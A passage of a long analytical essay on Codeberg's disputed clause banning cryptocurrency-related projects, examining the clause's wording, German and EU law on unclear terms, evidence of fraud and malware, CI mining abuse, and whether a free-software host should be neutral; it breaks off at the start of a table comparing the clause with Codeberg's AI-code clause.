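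The older sentence that Dr_Jeff quoted confirms that harmful projects already broke the terms before the vote. If the narrow reading is right, members went through a proposal, an assembly and a ballot to add an example of a power that Codeberg already had. That is awkward for the narrow reading, as defnull partly conceded.

A redundant rule would be odd but not absurd, since associations sometimes adopt rules to make a point. Codeberg wrote that the AI change "sends a strong signal about our mission", and naming cryptocurrency explicitly may also spare moderators arguments with people who publish scam tokens. But a member who wanted to send a signal about cryptocurrency probably wanted to object to more than fraud. The redundancy is therefore some evidence that at least part of the majority intended the broad reading.

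### What the presidium endorsed

The narrow reading has some official support. defnull had flatly denied that the clause bans every cryptocurrency project, and the presidium's lock note referred readers to defnull's comment "concerning the interpretation of this amendment". Without that referral, the narrow reading would be one commenter's opinion. traeai's copy labels defnull a first-time contributor to the repository, and nothing in it suggests that defnull holds an office.

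The commenter who had relied on the title and the banner later apologised in an edit and wrote that "dpk" had confirmed defnull's interpretation. Codeberg's newsletter lists dpk, Daphne Preston-Kendal, among the eight people elected to the presidium for 2025 to 2027. traeai's copy, which omits most usernames, has no separate comment from an officer confirming the interpretation. Preston-Kendal may have posted the presidium's lock note or confirmed the interpretation somewhere else. If the edit refers to the lock note, there was only one endorsement. The commenter accepted the correction with some irritation, calling it "truly bizarre" that people had to dig through a thread to find out what the rule meant.

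The endorsement matters a lot in practice. The presidium appointed three people to the executive board for 2025–2026, and all three were presidium members. The people most likely to settle a dispute over a wallet therefore belong, or recently belonged, to the body that pointed to the narrow reading.

The note is good evidence of how Codeberg will apply the clause for now, but it doesn't settle what the clause means. It is less authoritative on what the members decided, because the presidium neither asked them to approve defnull's interpretation nor put it in the terms, where a new user would look. The presidium that members elect in 2027 could also take a different view.

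Adding the word "fraudulent" before "cryptocurrency" in the text could settle the question. The proposal's author had thought clarifications possible, but none appeared in the thread before the presidium locked it. マリウス, writing after Codeberg's announcement about AI, still found cryptocurrency listed under content that harms Codeberg's reputation. Whether officers could add the word without another ballot depends on which rule members voted for, which is itself in dispute. The change would clarify the rule if they voted for the narrow version, but overturn their decision if they voted for the broad one.

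### What "such as" means

Suppose a park has a sign reading "No dangerous animals, such as snakes", and a visitor arrives with a harmless corn snake. The warden could reasonably turn the visitor away, because whoever wrote the sign evidently considers snakes dangerous and may have named them so that wardens wouldn't have to tell species apart. The visitor could just as reasonably reply that the sign prohibits dangerous animals and a corn snake isn't one.

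Other signs are easier to interpret. "No alcoholic drinks, such as beer" doesn't exclude alcohol-free beer, because anyone can read the label and see that it isn't alcoholic. "No pets, such as snakes" does exclude a pet corn snake, because it is still a pet even though it's harmless. An exception is most convincing when people can easily check that the general description doesn't fit.

Codeberg's clause is more like the sign about dangerous animals than the one about beer. Nobody can tell by looking at a repository whether it harms Codeberg's reputation, and people often name an example to avoid that kind of judgement. The grammar therefore slightly favours the broad reading. Defnull was unfair to accuse critics of reading the clause backwards, since people normally use "such as" to introduce things they think fit the description.

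The critics overstate their case too. The commenter who apologised still insisted that there was "no world" in which the proposal's title could mean anything but a ban on all cryptocurrency projects. But plurals often describe what is typical, as in "dogs bark", which can be true even if some dogs don't. In *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a participant who had seen defnull's explanation accepted it as the intent of the rule, but called the rule "extraordinarily poorly worded" and said the text clearly meant something else. "Clearly" is too strong, but otherwise this is probably the best description. The officers have adopted the narrow reading even though the wording leans towards the broad one.

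### Reputation and misconduct

If the list of harms is open-ended, as the proposal's author says, and the narrow reading is also correct, moderators may remove a project that has nothing to do with cryptocurrency and keep a harmless wallet. Their decisions would then depend on what counts as harm to reputation, which the clause doesn't define.

Defnull treated it as much the same thing as misconduct, but one can occur without the other. For example, a newspaper might report that a ransomware gang collects its payments with a Monero wallet whose code is on Codeberg. The wallet's author would have done nothing wrong, but the report could embarrass Codeberg far more than a token scam that nobody noticed. A moderator who followed defnull's comment would keep the wallet, while one who followed only the words of the clause could remove it, even on the narrow reading.

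Honest projects therefore need defnull's addition as well as the narrow reading. Without the addition, their developers might be less sure whether they are allowed than under a complete ban, when a wallet developer would at least know to look for another host. Ronacher, writing about the AI-code clause, wanted a code host above all to be "predictable", and the outcome of a reputation test is hard to predict.

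The CBOR toolkit's developer asked in the thread who would judge the damage, and suggested an "opaque select committee" or corporate sponsors. Another commenter answered, "community, lol", and someone else asked whether the community would then vote on every removal. No officer replied. Defnull's comment implies that moderators will decide, project by project.

The toolkit's author also argued that the clause's vagueness had damaged Codeberg's reputation, and joked that the clause should therefore be prohibited under its own terms. The serious point is that a forge's reputation differs between people who hate cryptocurrency and people who develop it, so moderators have to decide whose opinion counts.

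### Hard cases

The table applies both readings to eight kinds of project. Here, the narrow reading includes defnull's view that the harm must come from misconduct. Codeberg has not published a ruling on any of the eight. Only the verdict on scams has something like official support, because the presidium referred readers to a comment that treats scams as covered by the rule.

| Project | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Basis for the verdict |
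|---|---|---|---|
| A token whose makers plan to take buyers' money and disappear | Must go | Must go | Codeberg, indirectly, through the presidium's note |
| An honest Bitcoin or Monero wallet | Must go | May stay | Inferred from defnull's general argument |
| A cryptocurrency that a student writes to learn how blockchains work | Must go | May stay | Inferred |
| DirectDemocracy, the voting app with its own currency | Must go | May stay | Inferred; its author raised the case, but no officer answered in the thread |
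| A library for CBOR, a data format that Cardano uses | May stay, unless "related" covers anything a cryptocurrency uses | May stay | Inferred |
| The programming language Zig, whose standard library includes Bitcoin's signature curve | May stay, with the same proviso | May stay | Inferred |
| General hash and zero-knowledge libraries | May stay, with the same proviso | May stay | Inferred |
| A project that only accepts cryptocurrency donations | Probably may stay | May stay | Inferred; SourceHut exempts such projects, but Codeberg has not addressed them |

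The two readings give different results for the wallet, the student's project and DirectDemocracy, because all three are clearly cryptocurrency software and none is a scam. The libraries and Zig raise the separate question of how closely a project must be connected with cryptocurrency to count as "related".

The programming language Zig shows how hard it can be to decide what the rule covers. A Bitcoin wallet authorises a payment with a digital signature, which it produces using a mathematical curve called secp256k1. One commenter said that the US standards agency NIST recommends a different curve, and that hardly anything except cryptocurrency uses secp256k1. The commenter added that Zig is practically the only language with secp256k1 in its standard library. Another joked that Codeberg should ban Zig because people use it in software that helps to run Solana, a cryptocurrency the commenter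 blamed for most scam tokens.

The toolkit's author took the worry much further. The author's list of projects that might be "related" included these:

- Hash functions such as BLAKE and the SHA family, which includes SHA-256.
- Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.
- Signature schemes.
- Peer-to-peer networking.
- The algorithms by which groups of computers agree on a shared record.

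The author concluded that people should assume Codeberg was "basically anti-cryptography". This follows only if a project is related to cryptocurrency whenever some cryptocurrency uses it, and by that standard Codeberg would also have to ban Linux. It is more natural to judge a project by its purpose: hash libraries and CBOR serve all kinds of software, while a wallet exists to handle cryptocurrency. A library that contained only secp256k1 would still be a borderline case, as would a zero-knowledge library that only blockchain projects used.

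The test of purpose is common sense, but Codeberg hasn't adopted it in the terms. Because of this uncertainty, the toolkit's author decided to add no more projects and to move away from the site, even though none of the existing ones was cryptocurrency-related by the author's own interpretation. The narrow reading, under which only misconduct counts, would make most such worries unnecessary, because moderators wouldn't have to decide how closely CBOR is related to Cardano.

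### What German law does with unclear terms

Section 305c of the German Civil Code covers unclear standard terms. In the translation on LawEuro, doubts about interpretation "are resolved against the user". "User" here means the party that imposes the terms on the other (*Verwender* in the German text, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB)* (2025)), so on Codeberg it refers to the association rather than a person with an account.

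The rule very probably applies. In *On the Cloudflare Tor takedown*, a statement about an earlier removal of lists of personal data, Codeberg acknowledged that EU and German law bind it because it was founded in Germany and hosts the site there. The law firm WBS Law lists internet services among the usual settings for standard terms. It explains that consumers influence terms only if they can negotiate the content, and that a chance to sign is not enough. People who open a Codeberg account cannot negotiate its terms.

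The terms of use govern accounts, and most account holders are not members of the association, which Codeberg tells prospective members is optional to join. For most account holders, then, the terms are an agreement with a service provider. Codeberg might object that its members wrote the terms, because the law on standard terms does not extend to company law and an association's internal rules raise a similar issue. That objection is a little stronger against a voting member, though even a member accepts the terms as an account holder.

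If a court found both readings tenable, it would therefore have to prefer the one that favours the developer of an honest wallet. The vagueness that critics complain about may be that developer's best legal protection. The presidium's note would also help, since Codeberg could hardly insist on the broad reading in court after directing the public to the narrow one. But Codeberg could remove this protection by rewriting the clause to ban all cryptocurrency projects unmistakably, and under the current wording a court would still have to decide exactly what harms a reputation.

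Section 305c also excludes a provision from the contract if it is so unusual, particularly given how the contract looks, that the other party need not expect it. If the cryptocurrency clause is inside a rule about hate and violence, as defnull reported, a wallet author could argue that nobody would look for it there. This argument is weak for anyone who saw the banner and stronger for someone who opens an account after the banner has gone, although forges commonly restrict content and a court might not find this restriction so unusual.

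Section 305b may also help authors who ask in advance, because it gives individually agreed terms priority over standard ones. A clear written promise from Codeberg that a project may stay could outweigh the clause, but an informal remark from a volunteer moderator might not.

### EU rules on clear terms and removals

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, addresses unclear rules more directly. Article 14 requires providers to set out their restrictions on users' content in their terms, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". They must also apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to the rights of the people affected. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation*, a legal study mainly about very large platforms, treats Article 14 as a possible way to bring fundamental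 rights into disputes between platforms and their users, provided it is connected to established human-rights standards. A wallet author is therefore unlikely to have an easy free-speech claim against a small forge.

Article 17, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires a host that removes content or suspends an account for breaking its terms to give the affected person a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the contractual ground, set out the facts, explain why the content is incompatible with that ground, and tell the person how to contest the decision. On the broad reading, Codeberg would only need to explain why a project is cryptocurrency-related, but on the narrow reading it would also need to explain how the project harms its reputation, which is much harder for an honest wallet. The duty doesn't cover "deceptive high-volume commercial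 content", so Codeberg could probably remove mass-produced token scams without writing to each account.

Codeberg's size doesn't exempt it from either article. The act excuses small enterprises from some duties, such as running a formal complaints system, and Codeberg, an association with two part-time employees, presumably qualifies. But that exemption covers only the section on online platforms, which doesn't include the duties to write clear terms and give reasons.

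A more serious doubt is whether the act applies to Codeberg at all. It regulates services normally provided for payment, and Codeberg's is free. Lawyers could argue over whether donations and membership fees count as payment. The closest parallel is Mastodon, a German organisation that runs two servers for its free social network and says it depends on its supporters. Kollmann (2026), in *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, reported that Mastodon had several exchanges with Germany's Federal Network Agency in the first half of 2026 about complying with the act. Mastodon planned to update its terms that December to include its content rules, moderation and appeal procedures, and other information the act requires.

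The parallel is imperfect because Mastodon also sells services to commercial customers, and a regulator's questions aren't a court ruling. Still, the questions suggest that being free to use may not exempt Codeberg. If Article 14 applies, Codeberg has to state its restrictions clearly in the terms themselves, so the narrow reading belongs there rather than in a comment in a locked thread.

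## Does hosting cryptocurrency code harm the host or its users?

Codeberg's clause treats cryptocurrency projects as a threat to the association's reputation, and supporters add that such projects hurt the public. These claims cover separate harms, namely fraud, malicious code that attacks the computers of people who run it, and a forge's loss of reputation or computing power. There is plenty of evidence of fraud and malicious code, but little of it concerns projects that only a ban on the whole category would remove.

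### Money lost to fraud

DeVault was right that cryptocurrency has strong links to fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. Those that mention cryptocurrency account for only 18 per cent of complaints but 54 per cent of reported losses, or $11.37 billion.

Investment fraud makes up about $7.3 billion of the total. Criminal gangs, mostly in Southeast Asia and often using trafficked people as forced labour, contact victims by text message, social media or dating app. They persuade the victims to send cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits. When a victim tries to withdraw the money, the gang demands taxes and fees and then disappears.

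Many victims never complain to the FBI, so the true losses are probably higher. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses involving cryptocurrency at $80.7 billion. That is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, the same ratio as for online crime as a whole, so the estimate seems to add no information specific to cryptocurrency.

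These figures provide very little evidence about open-source code. The FBI applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that "contains some reference to virtual currency", which often means only that the criminal wanted to be paid that way. The label covers 23,797 extortion complaints, for example. It would also cover a complaint from a pensioner who was sent by a fake support technician to a kiosk that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. In a supplement, the FBI (2026) counted more than 13,400 complaints involving such kiosks, with losses of over $388 million.

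Each complaint has only one crime type, and malware accounts for 196 of the 181,565 that mention cryptocurrency. Those 196 people reported losing $15.7 million, about 0.1 per cent of the cryptocurrency total. Some thefts through malicious downloads may be under other headings, such as personal data breaches, and no heading shows where a victim got the software. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report how much money people lost through code on a forge. But the largest frauds can be carried out without a forge, using a convincing stranger and a fake website. The victim may well pay with a legitimate wallet, which has the same role in the fraud as the phone that received the first message.

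The FBI's figures also cannot confirm the belief of the ban's supporters that people use cryptocurrency mostly for fraud, because the FBI counts crimes and not honest payments.

### Malicious code on forges

One GitHub repository looked like a blockchain application, but running it also started a hidden program that stole the user's cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, were probably fake.

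The example comes from *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024). They searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories within 30 days of each other. They then kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up most of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth of the total.

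This left 18,617 repositories. About 90 per cent were no longer on GitHub when the team checked, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. In a test on a known malware campaign, the method found 81 per cent of the campaign's 847 repositories.

The team could not examine the deleted code, so it counted words in the repositories' names. The most common words suggested pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots. From similar repositories that were still online, the team inferred that most of the deleted ones were malware in disguise. This is plausible, but names are weak evidence of how many of the repositories involved cryptocurrency. The team's list of cryptocurrency words includes "autoclicker" and "executor", which could equally describe game cheats. The four clearest words on the list, "crypto", "wallet", "trading" and "solana", occur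 882 times among roughly 16,800 deleted repositories, so at most about 5 per cent of the names contain them.

The security company Sophos found a similar figure in a smaller network of repositories with hidden malware. In its paper *The strange tale of ischhfd83*, 58 per cent of the repositories posed as game cheats, about 24 per cent as hacking tools and 5 per cent as cryptocurrency tools. A forge that banned whole categories because criminals use them as bait would therefore start with game cheats. Each victim of a cryptocurrency lure may lose more money, however, because they probably own cryptocurrency, and stolen coins are very hard to recover.

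Neither study sampled cryptocurrency projects in general, so neither shows what share of them is malicious. But He and colleagues provide some support for DeVault's point about incentives. They classified a sample of the surviving repositories by hand, and 13 per cent were blockchain projects that did not appear to be spam or malware. If a coin's developers profit from attention, one would expect some of them to buy fake popularity. AI projects made up a larger share, at 17 per cent.

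Supporters can also point to how convincing the fakes have become. Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* describes a fake version of the AI assistant OpenClaw with polished, detailed documentation and its own web page. A volunteer who glanced at it would probably have let it stay. But a ban on cryptocurrency projects would not have helped, because the lure had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek lists malware that secretly mines coins on victims' computers among the programs spread by another GitHub campaign. The ban would not have helped there either, because the operators had no need to present the malware as cryptocurrency software.

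### What has happened on Codeberg

Criminals use Codeberg to spread malware. Codeberg's *How blocklists prevent the internet to be decentralized and safe* describes recurring waves of malicious uploads. The team estimates that someone reports the file by email in only 1 per cent of cases, and moderators then usually remove it after a few dozen downloads at most. In the rest, the team learns of the problem when users complain that they can't reach the site, because somebody has put Codeberg's whole domain on a list of dangerous addresses. By then, people have downloaded the file several thousand times. Codeberg tried a free virus scanner on uploads, but it never found anything. abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database*, a public catalogue of addresses that spread malware, also has an entry for Codeberg.

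This is the best evidence that bad content damages Codeberg's standing. As a result, developers who have done nothing wrong lose access to their projects or miss emails. In the post, the team also objects to blocklists that disrupt service for many legitimate users "just because we observe a few bad actors". Critics of the cryptocurrency clause could borrow this argument, which is very close to what wallet developers say about the ban.

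*We stay strong against hate and hatred* (2025), a Codeberg blog post, describes another attack that hurt Codeberg's reputation. In February 2025, somebody tagged users in abusive posts, 100 at a time, so that Codeberg's servers would email them the abuse. The mail server struggled, the site was briefly down, and some users asked Codeberg to delete their data. Volunteers also fight advertising spam, phishing and malware "week to week", according to the post.

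Neither post mentions cryptocurrency. Nobody in traeai's copy of the thread named a cryptocurrency project that had harmed Codeberg. マリウス complained that the clause sounded like a substitute for an actual number of bad cases. SourceHut's record also offers little evidence for supporters of the ban. When DeVault announced SourceHut's cryptocurrency ban in 2022, he wrote that the site had banned only two users in its history, not counting bulk spam, mining abuse and similar cases. One had harassed maintainers and the other had advocated child sexual abuse. Unless SourceHut counted scammers as spammers, it had not banned anyone for a cryptocurrency scam before it prohibited all cryptocurrency projects.

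It is reasonable to think that cryptocurrency projects could harm Codeberg's reputation, since a widely reported scam on the site would embarrass the association. So far, though, the claim is based on argument rather than evidence of actual harm.

### Mining on test servers

The trouble miners have caused forges is much better documented. *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports over a thousand repositories that used GitHub's free test service to mine. According to LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, one miner hidden in a free test job earned about $2.50 a month, so 60 running at once would match a full-time income in Vietnam, where the attacker seemed to live.

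The remedies that hosts and researchers have proposed all address what people do with the servers. GitHub (2021) began requiring a project's maintainers to approve the first test run from any new contributor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed detecting jobs that use memory the way miners do and slowing them down until mining no longer pays.

Codeberg already has a strict defence of this kind. Users must apply for access to its main test service, and a volunteer reviews each request. Codeberg's *Request what you need* warns that the host may refuse new users, to keep spam accounts from abusing its computing power. Projects must also be public and do what their description says. A ban on cryptocurrency code would add little to these checks.

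### Electricity and honest uses

The complaint about wasted energy is true of Bitcoin, whose miners by most estimates use about as much electricity as a medium-sized country. It is no longer true of Ethereum, which cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent in 2022 by switching to a method called "proof of stake". This method chooses who adds the next entries from among people who have locked up some of Ethereum's currency as a deposit. A rule against "cryptocurrency related" projects does not distinguish between the two currencies.

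Even for Bitcoin, deleting a wallet from Codeberg would save almost no electricity. Miners' earnings depend mainly on Bitcoin's price and on the new coins and fees they collect, and moving a wallet's source code to another forge affects none of these. Energy use may still be a good reason to disapprove of Bitcoin or to refuse to be associated with it.

The evidence on honest uses is also poor. Nobody in the dispute has produced figures on how many people rely on cryptocurrency because of sanctions, censorship or high inflation. The account of someone in Russia buying medicine is testimony at best. DeVault's 2021 concession that people in a few collapsed economies use cryptocurrency as money is more persuasive, because it goes against his own case. The two accounts together make it hard to believe cryptocurrency has no legitimate uses, but they don't show whether the benefits outweigh the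 fraud.

Sanctions evasion can also do serious harm. In a 2025 public warning, the FBI blamed North Korea, a heavily sanctioned state, for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A wallet that helps a dissident get around financial controls may help a thief do the same, and its developer can't choose who uses it. So even with better statistics on worldwide use, a Codeberg moderator still wouldn't know what to do about a particular wallet.

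### Rules about categories and rules about conduct

A forge can prohibit abuse without excluding a kind of software, as GitHub does. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid fraud, phishing, cryptocurrency mining and using the site to deliver malware. They also forbid using its servers to solicit for get-rich-quick schemes, and activity done in return for tokens or "airdrops" (free handouts of a cryptocurrency). An honest wallet breaks none of these rules, nor the ban on mining at GitLab, another large forge.

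Rules like GitHub's are only as effective as their enforcement. He and colleagues found thousands of suspicious repositories on GitHub, although it already prohibited malware and fake stars. Codeberg says GitHub reacted much more slowly to malware reports than Codeberg does. Speed matters because 84 per cent of the repositories in the fake-star study were active for less than ten days.

A ban on the whole category is easier to apply, since moderators don't have to decide who is honest. An example with invented numbers shows what that convenience could cost. Suppose the following:

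- A forge hosts 1,000 cryptocurrency projects, of which 50 are scams and 950 are harmless.
- A moderator needs three minutes to see that a project is about cryptocurrency and never gets this wrong.
- Deciding whether a project is a scam takes 20 minutes. Moderators recognise 60 per cent of the scams they examine, and mistake 2 per cent of harmless projects for scams.
- Users report 100 projects, of which 40 are scams.
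- If the forge allows exceptions to a ban, 400 harmless developers and 20 scammers apply for one.

| Rule | Scams removed | Harmless projects removed | Moderators' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ban, moderators check every project | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| Category ban with exceptions, moderators check every project | 42 | 558 | 190 |
| Category ban, moderators check only reported projects | 40 | 60 | 5 |
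| Conduct rule, moderators check every project | 30 | 19 | 333 |
| Conduct rule, moderators check only reported projects | 24 | 1 | 33 |

If moderators check every project, the ban without exceptions removes 20 more scams than the conduct rule and takes less than a sixth of the time. But it also removes 931 more harmless projects, about 47 for each additional scam. That ratio depends heavily on how common scams are. If half of the 1,000 projects were scams, the ban would remove fewer than three additional harmless projects for each additional scam, which many people would accept. Nobody has published the real proportion on Codeberg.

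Supporters have a better case if moderators act only on reports, which is more realistic for volunteers. The ban then removes 16 more scams and 59 more harmless projects than the conduct rule, and it saves 28 hours. But 890 harmless projects break the rules and stay up only because nobody has reported them. Anyone with a grudge against a wallet's developer could have the wallet removed by reporting it. Defnull says moderators can dismiss such complaints, but that is true only under the narrow reading.

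The example favours the ban by assuming that moderators recognise every cryptocurrency project. A scammer who knows about the ban can present the same malware as a game cheat, or open an account on another forge. Supporters say that excluded projects can move without much trouble. This is especially true of scammers, who, unlike the developers of an established wallet, have no contributors or bug reports to bring along. The ban would therefore probably protect Codeberg's reputation more than it would protect people from losing money.

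## May a free-software host choose among lawful free-software projects?

If Codeberg may choose which software to support, it hardly needs evidence of harm. It probably has the legal right to choose. Ronacher, who opposes the ban on AI-generated code, still wrote that Codeberg is "entirely within its rights" to run the site as it likes. Critics object that a host founded to promote free software shouldn't use that right against lawful free software. In traeai's copy of the thread, the developer of the CBOR toolkit called the cryptocurrency clause "political cover" for rejecting people whose code is legal.

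### What Codeberg is for

Codeberg e.V. exists to promote "the creation, collection, distribution and preservation" of free software and free content, according to section 2 of its *Bylaws* (in the association's unofficial English translation). Its wider aim is equal access to knowledge and education. It must act selflessly and may spend its money only on the purposes in the bylaws.

The founders wrote in the preamble that it was a paradox for millions of volunteers to write software for the public and then hand control of it to commercial platforms, most of them subject to US law. They wanted a non-profit platform instead, one that didn't depend on proprietary services. Neither the preamble nor section 2 ranks free software by subject.

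Codeberg was already selective before 2026. Besides requiring free licences and limiting private storage, it stopped offering mirrors that automatically copy repositories from other sites, because people who had tried Codeberg and left never deleted their mirrors. It reviews large projects and may refuse service if it finds their use of resources unreasonable. It judges requests for private space case by case and is more generous to people who contribute a lot to free software, while those who contribute nothing have to use another host.

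In the same FAQ, Codeberg wrote that it wants to give "every free/libre software project" equal chances and the resources it needs. A wallet with a free licence is such a project, so this aim is hard to reconcile with a ban on cryptocurrency projects as a category. Supporters of the bans could quote Codeberg's statement, in the same answer, that it does not want to become a "general-purpose code forge", but Codeberg was explaining why nobody can pay it to host proprietary or private work.

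In 2025 the members also changed the licence rule. Until then, the terms allowed only licences approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, which maintain standards for free licences. Many blogs, conference slides and pieces of game art had suitable licences that were on neither list. Codeberg had quietly tolerated them, but found that the rule confused people or scared them away. It therefore wrote its own rule for which licences are free enough, and said that relying less on outside organisations strengthened its independence.

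That change let more projects in, but it is a useful precedent for critics of the cryptocurrency clause. Codeberg rewrote its terms in 2025 because they seemed to forbid projects its officers would happily host. If the narrow reading is right, the cryptocurrency clause has the same problem.

Codeberg has never been politically neutral either. After the abuse campaign of February 2025, it promised to keep fighting far-right ideologies and encouraged readers to consider joining political movements, parties or protests. It argued that discrimination hurts free software directly, because the targets include some of its best developers, designers and translators. But this was a response to harassment, and Codeberg did not use it to exclude any kind of program.

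The earlier rules concerned a project's licence, its use of resources, or what its owner did to other people. A project can now meet all of those rules and still be unwelcome because of how its author wrote it or, if the cryptocurrency clause is read broadly, because of its subject.

### Free licences don't oblige anyone to host

マリウス moved to Codeberg partly for its "freedom", and complained that the new terms had begun to take it away. Spelled out, the objection would run roughly like this:

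1. Anyone may use free software for any purpose.
2. A host that promotes free software should therefore accept it whatever its purpose.
3. Handling cryptocurrency is a lawful purpose.

Conclusion: Codeberg should accept cryptocurrency projects.

The first premise is standard. The statutes of The Document Foundation, the Berlin foundation behind the office software LibreOffice, describe free software as software that "can be used for any purpose". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids discrimination by "fields of endeavor", such as business or genetic research, and requires technological neutrality. A ban on cryptocurrency seems at first to violate both requirements.

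But both clauses are about licences. The first prevents an author from forbidding, say, companies to use a published program. The second prevents licence terms that depend on a particular technology. A wallet that Codeberg removes keeps its licence, and everyone who has a copy may still use, change and share it. The second premise therefore doesn't follow from the first, because letting everyone use a program doesn't give its author a right to somebody else's server.

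The definition also gives a little support to hosts that choose among projects. It says a licence may not restrict other software distributed alongside the licensed program, and the Open Source Initiative explains that distributors may "make their own choices about their own software". The clause assumes that distributors make choices, but it is meant to let them put open-source and proprietary programs on the same disc, so it doesn't settle what a forge should do.

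Mitchell, a lawyer, points out in *Acceptable Use* (2020) that nearly all online services forbid some things that their software's licences allow. Forgejo's licence, for example, lets anyone run a forge full of token scams, but Codeberg can run the same program and refuse to host them.

The free-software movement has standards for hosts as well as licences. In the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Ethical Repository Criteria Evaluations*, volunteers grade the operators of forges separately from the software they run. SourceHut received a B in March 2021, while GitHub and GitLab failed. That was more than a year before SourceHut banned cryptocurrency projects, so the grade doesn't show whether the evaluators would object to such a ban.

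Free-software distributors had refused lawful programs on political grounds before. In its *Public Statement on Neutrality of Free Software* (2019), F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, said it had always tried to stay neutral but would no longer carry apps that promoted the oppression or harassment of marginalised groups. The dispute was about a social-media site that advertised itself as a "free speech zone". The app Tusky stopped its users from logging in to the site. Fedilab's developers refused to add such a block to their app because they thought it ineffective and didn't want to decide who could use their tool.

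F-Droid respected both decisions. It argued that platforms need moderation, but that restrictions built into free software achieve little because anyone can remove them from the source code. It would reject an app that promoted the site, for example through its branding or by filling in the site's address for the user. It did not flag Fedilab, which only let people connect to the site.

Critics of Codeberg could accept this distinction. An honest wallet resembles Fedilab because its owner can use it to deal with good and bad people alike, while a repository that exists to sell a worthless coin resembles an app that promotes the site. A host that followed F-Droid's example would keep the wallet and reject the repository. F-Droid is therefore a precedent for taking a political stand, but a poor one for banning everything related to cryptocurrency.

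### Should a host be neutral anyway?

The second premise needs a better foundation than the definition of free software, and Ronacher offers one by treating a code host as infrastructure. In an essay that discusses the AI-code clause but doesn't mention cryptocurrency, Ronacher wrote that infrastructure doesn't have to be democratic, but should be predictable and "reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software it hosts. Ronacher added that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse in these respects than a corporation. A majority vote doesn't establish that a decision is good for the people who already depend on the site.

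This is a much better argument than the one about licences, because it identifies who loses. A developer who settles on a forge accumulates bug reports, contributors and links from other sites. If the rules change, that developer has to move all of this or lose it, while someone still choosing a forge can pick another one.

Defenders of Codeberg reply that it is a community space, and that the donors and members who pay for it and the volunteers who maintain it may decide how to use it, just as friends who share a server needn't open it to strangers. Anyone who disagrees can install Forgejo and set different rules. The Free Software Foundation's evaluators likewise note that people who run a forge's software on their own server avoid most of the ethical problems of relying on an operator.

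The comparison with friends is too generous to Codeberg, because Codeberg invites the public to open accounts and had about 165 registered accounts for every association member in late 2025. It is more like a public library, which chooses its books, and few people think every author has a right to shelf space. But readers can reasonably expect a library to choose according to its stated purpose and to warn them before it removes a section they use.

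How much neutrality a host owes also depends on how hard the host is to avoid. マリウス described GitHub as de facto "public infrastructure" because so much of the world's software is there. A ban on wallets at GitHub would do far more damage than one at Codeberg, which マリウス called a "backyard code forge". This difference weakens Ronacher's argument for now, but Ronacher wants associations such as Codeberg to become serious competitors to GitHub. If Codeberg does, more people will depend on it, and the case for neutrality will strengthen.

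Even large hosts are not fully neutral. GitHub prohibits software for generating unauthorised licence keys, although such software is obviously connected with breaking the law. Ronacher asked only for reasonable neutrality, and most people would probably let a host refuse some projects, so the disagreement is over what counts as a sufficient reason.

A ban can be predictable without being neutral. Ronacher suggested that if Codeberg wants no AI involvement at all, a harsher rule that said so would be preferable to the vague one it adopted. By the same reasoning, a rule that explicitly banned wallets, tokens and blockchain software would be preferable to a vague one. The present clause isn't neutral if it is read broadly, and project owners can't predict how it will be applied if it is read narrowly.

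When the presidium locked the thread, it called Codeberg "a grassroots democratic organization by our constitution". That constitution is the association's bylaws, which members can change only by a two-thirds majority. Members can change the terms of use by a simple majority, so the bylaws protect the general purpose of promoting free software but not any particular kind of software. The AI-code clause won 69 per cent of the ballots and would have met the two-thirds threshold, but nobody outside the association can tell whether the cryptocurrency clause would have.

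Requiring a two-thirds majority for any rule that excludes free software by subject would partly address Ronacher's concern. Members would still decide, but a temporary or narrow majority would find it harder to expel projects that had done nothing wrong.

### The two clauses compared

Codeberg defended its two bans very differently, though they are often mentioned together. The AI-code clause prohibits projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The reasons given in the clause are that such projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. Both reasons refer to requirements already in the terms.

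The copyright reason relates directly to Codeberg's purpose. A free licence works because somebody holds the rights to a program and grants them to everyone. If nobody knows who holds the rights to AI-written code, nobody can be sure its licence is valid. Cryptocurrency code doesn't raise this problem, because a person who writes a wallet by hand owns the copyright.

Codeberg explained further on its blog. It cited the load from AI companies' crawlers, the price of hardware and the electricity used by data centres, which it said already take 40 per cent of the local supply in Frankfurt. Codeberg also thinks AI tools weaken collaboration on free software. It said they encourage programmers to generate new programs for their own needs instead of improving shared ones, that maintainers have to review poor contributions, and that people who did their own work are accused of having used AI. It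 also objected to "license laundering", in which an AI system reproduces code without the condition that modified versions remain free.

Codeberg then sorted projects into three informal groups. It considers projects unlikely to be affected if they have an active community or a substantial history from before AI tools. It discourages small experiments and personal scripts but will probably tolerate them. It may no longer welcome projects that AI agents write on their own, or that use far more resources than their few developers could have needed without AI.

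| | AI-code clause | Cryptocurrency clause |
|---|---|---|
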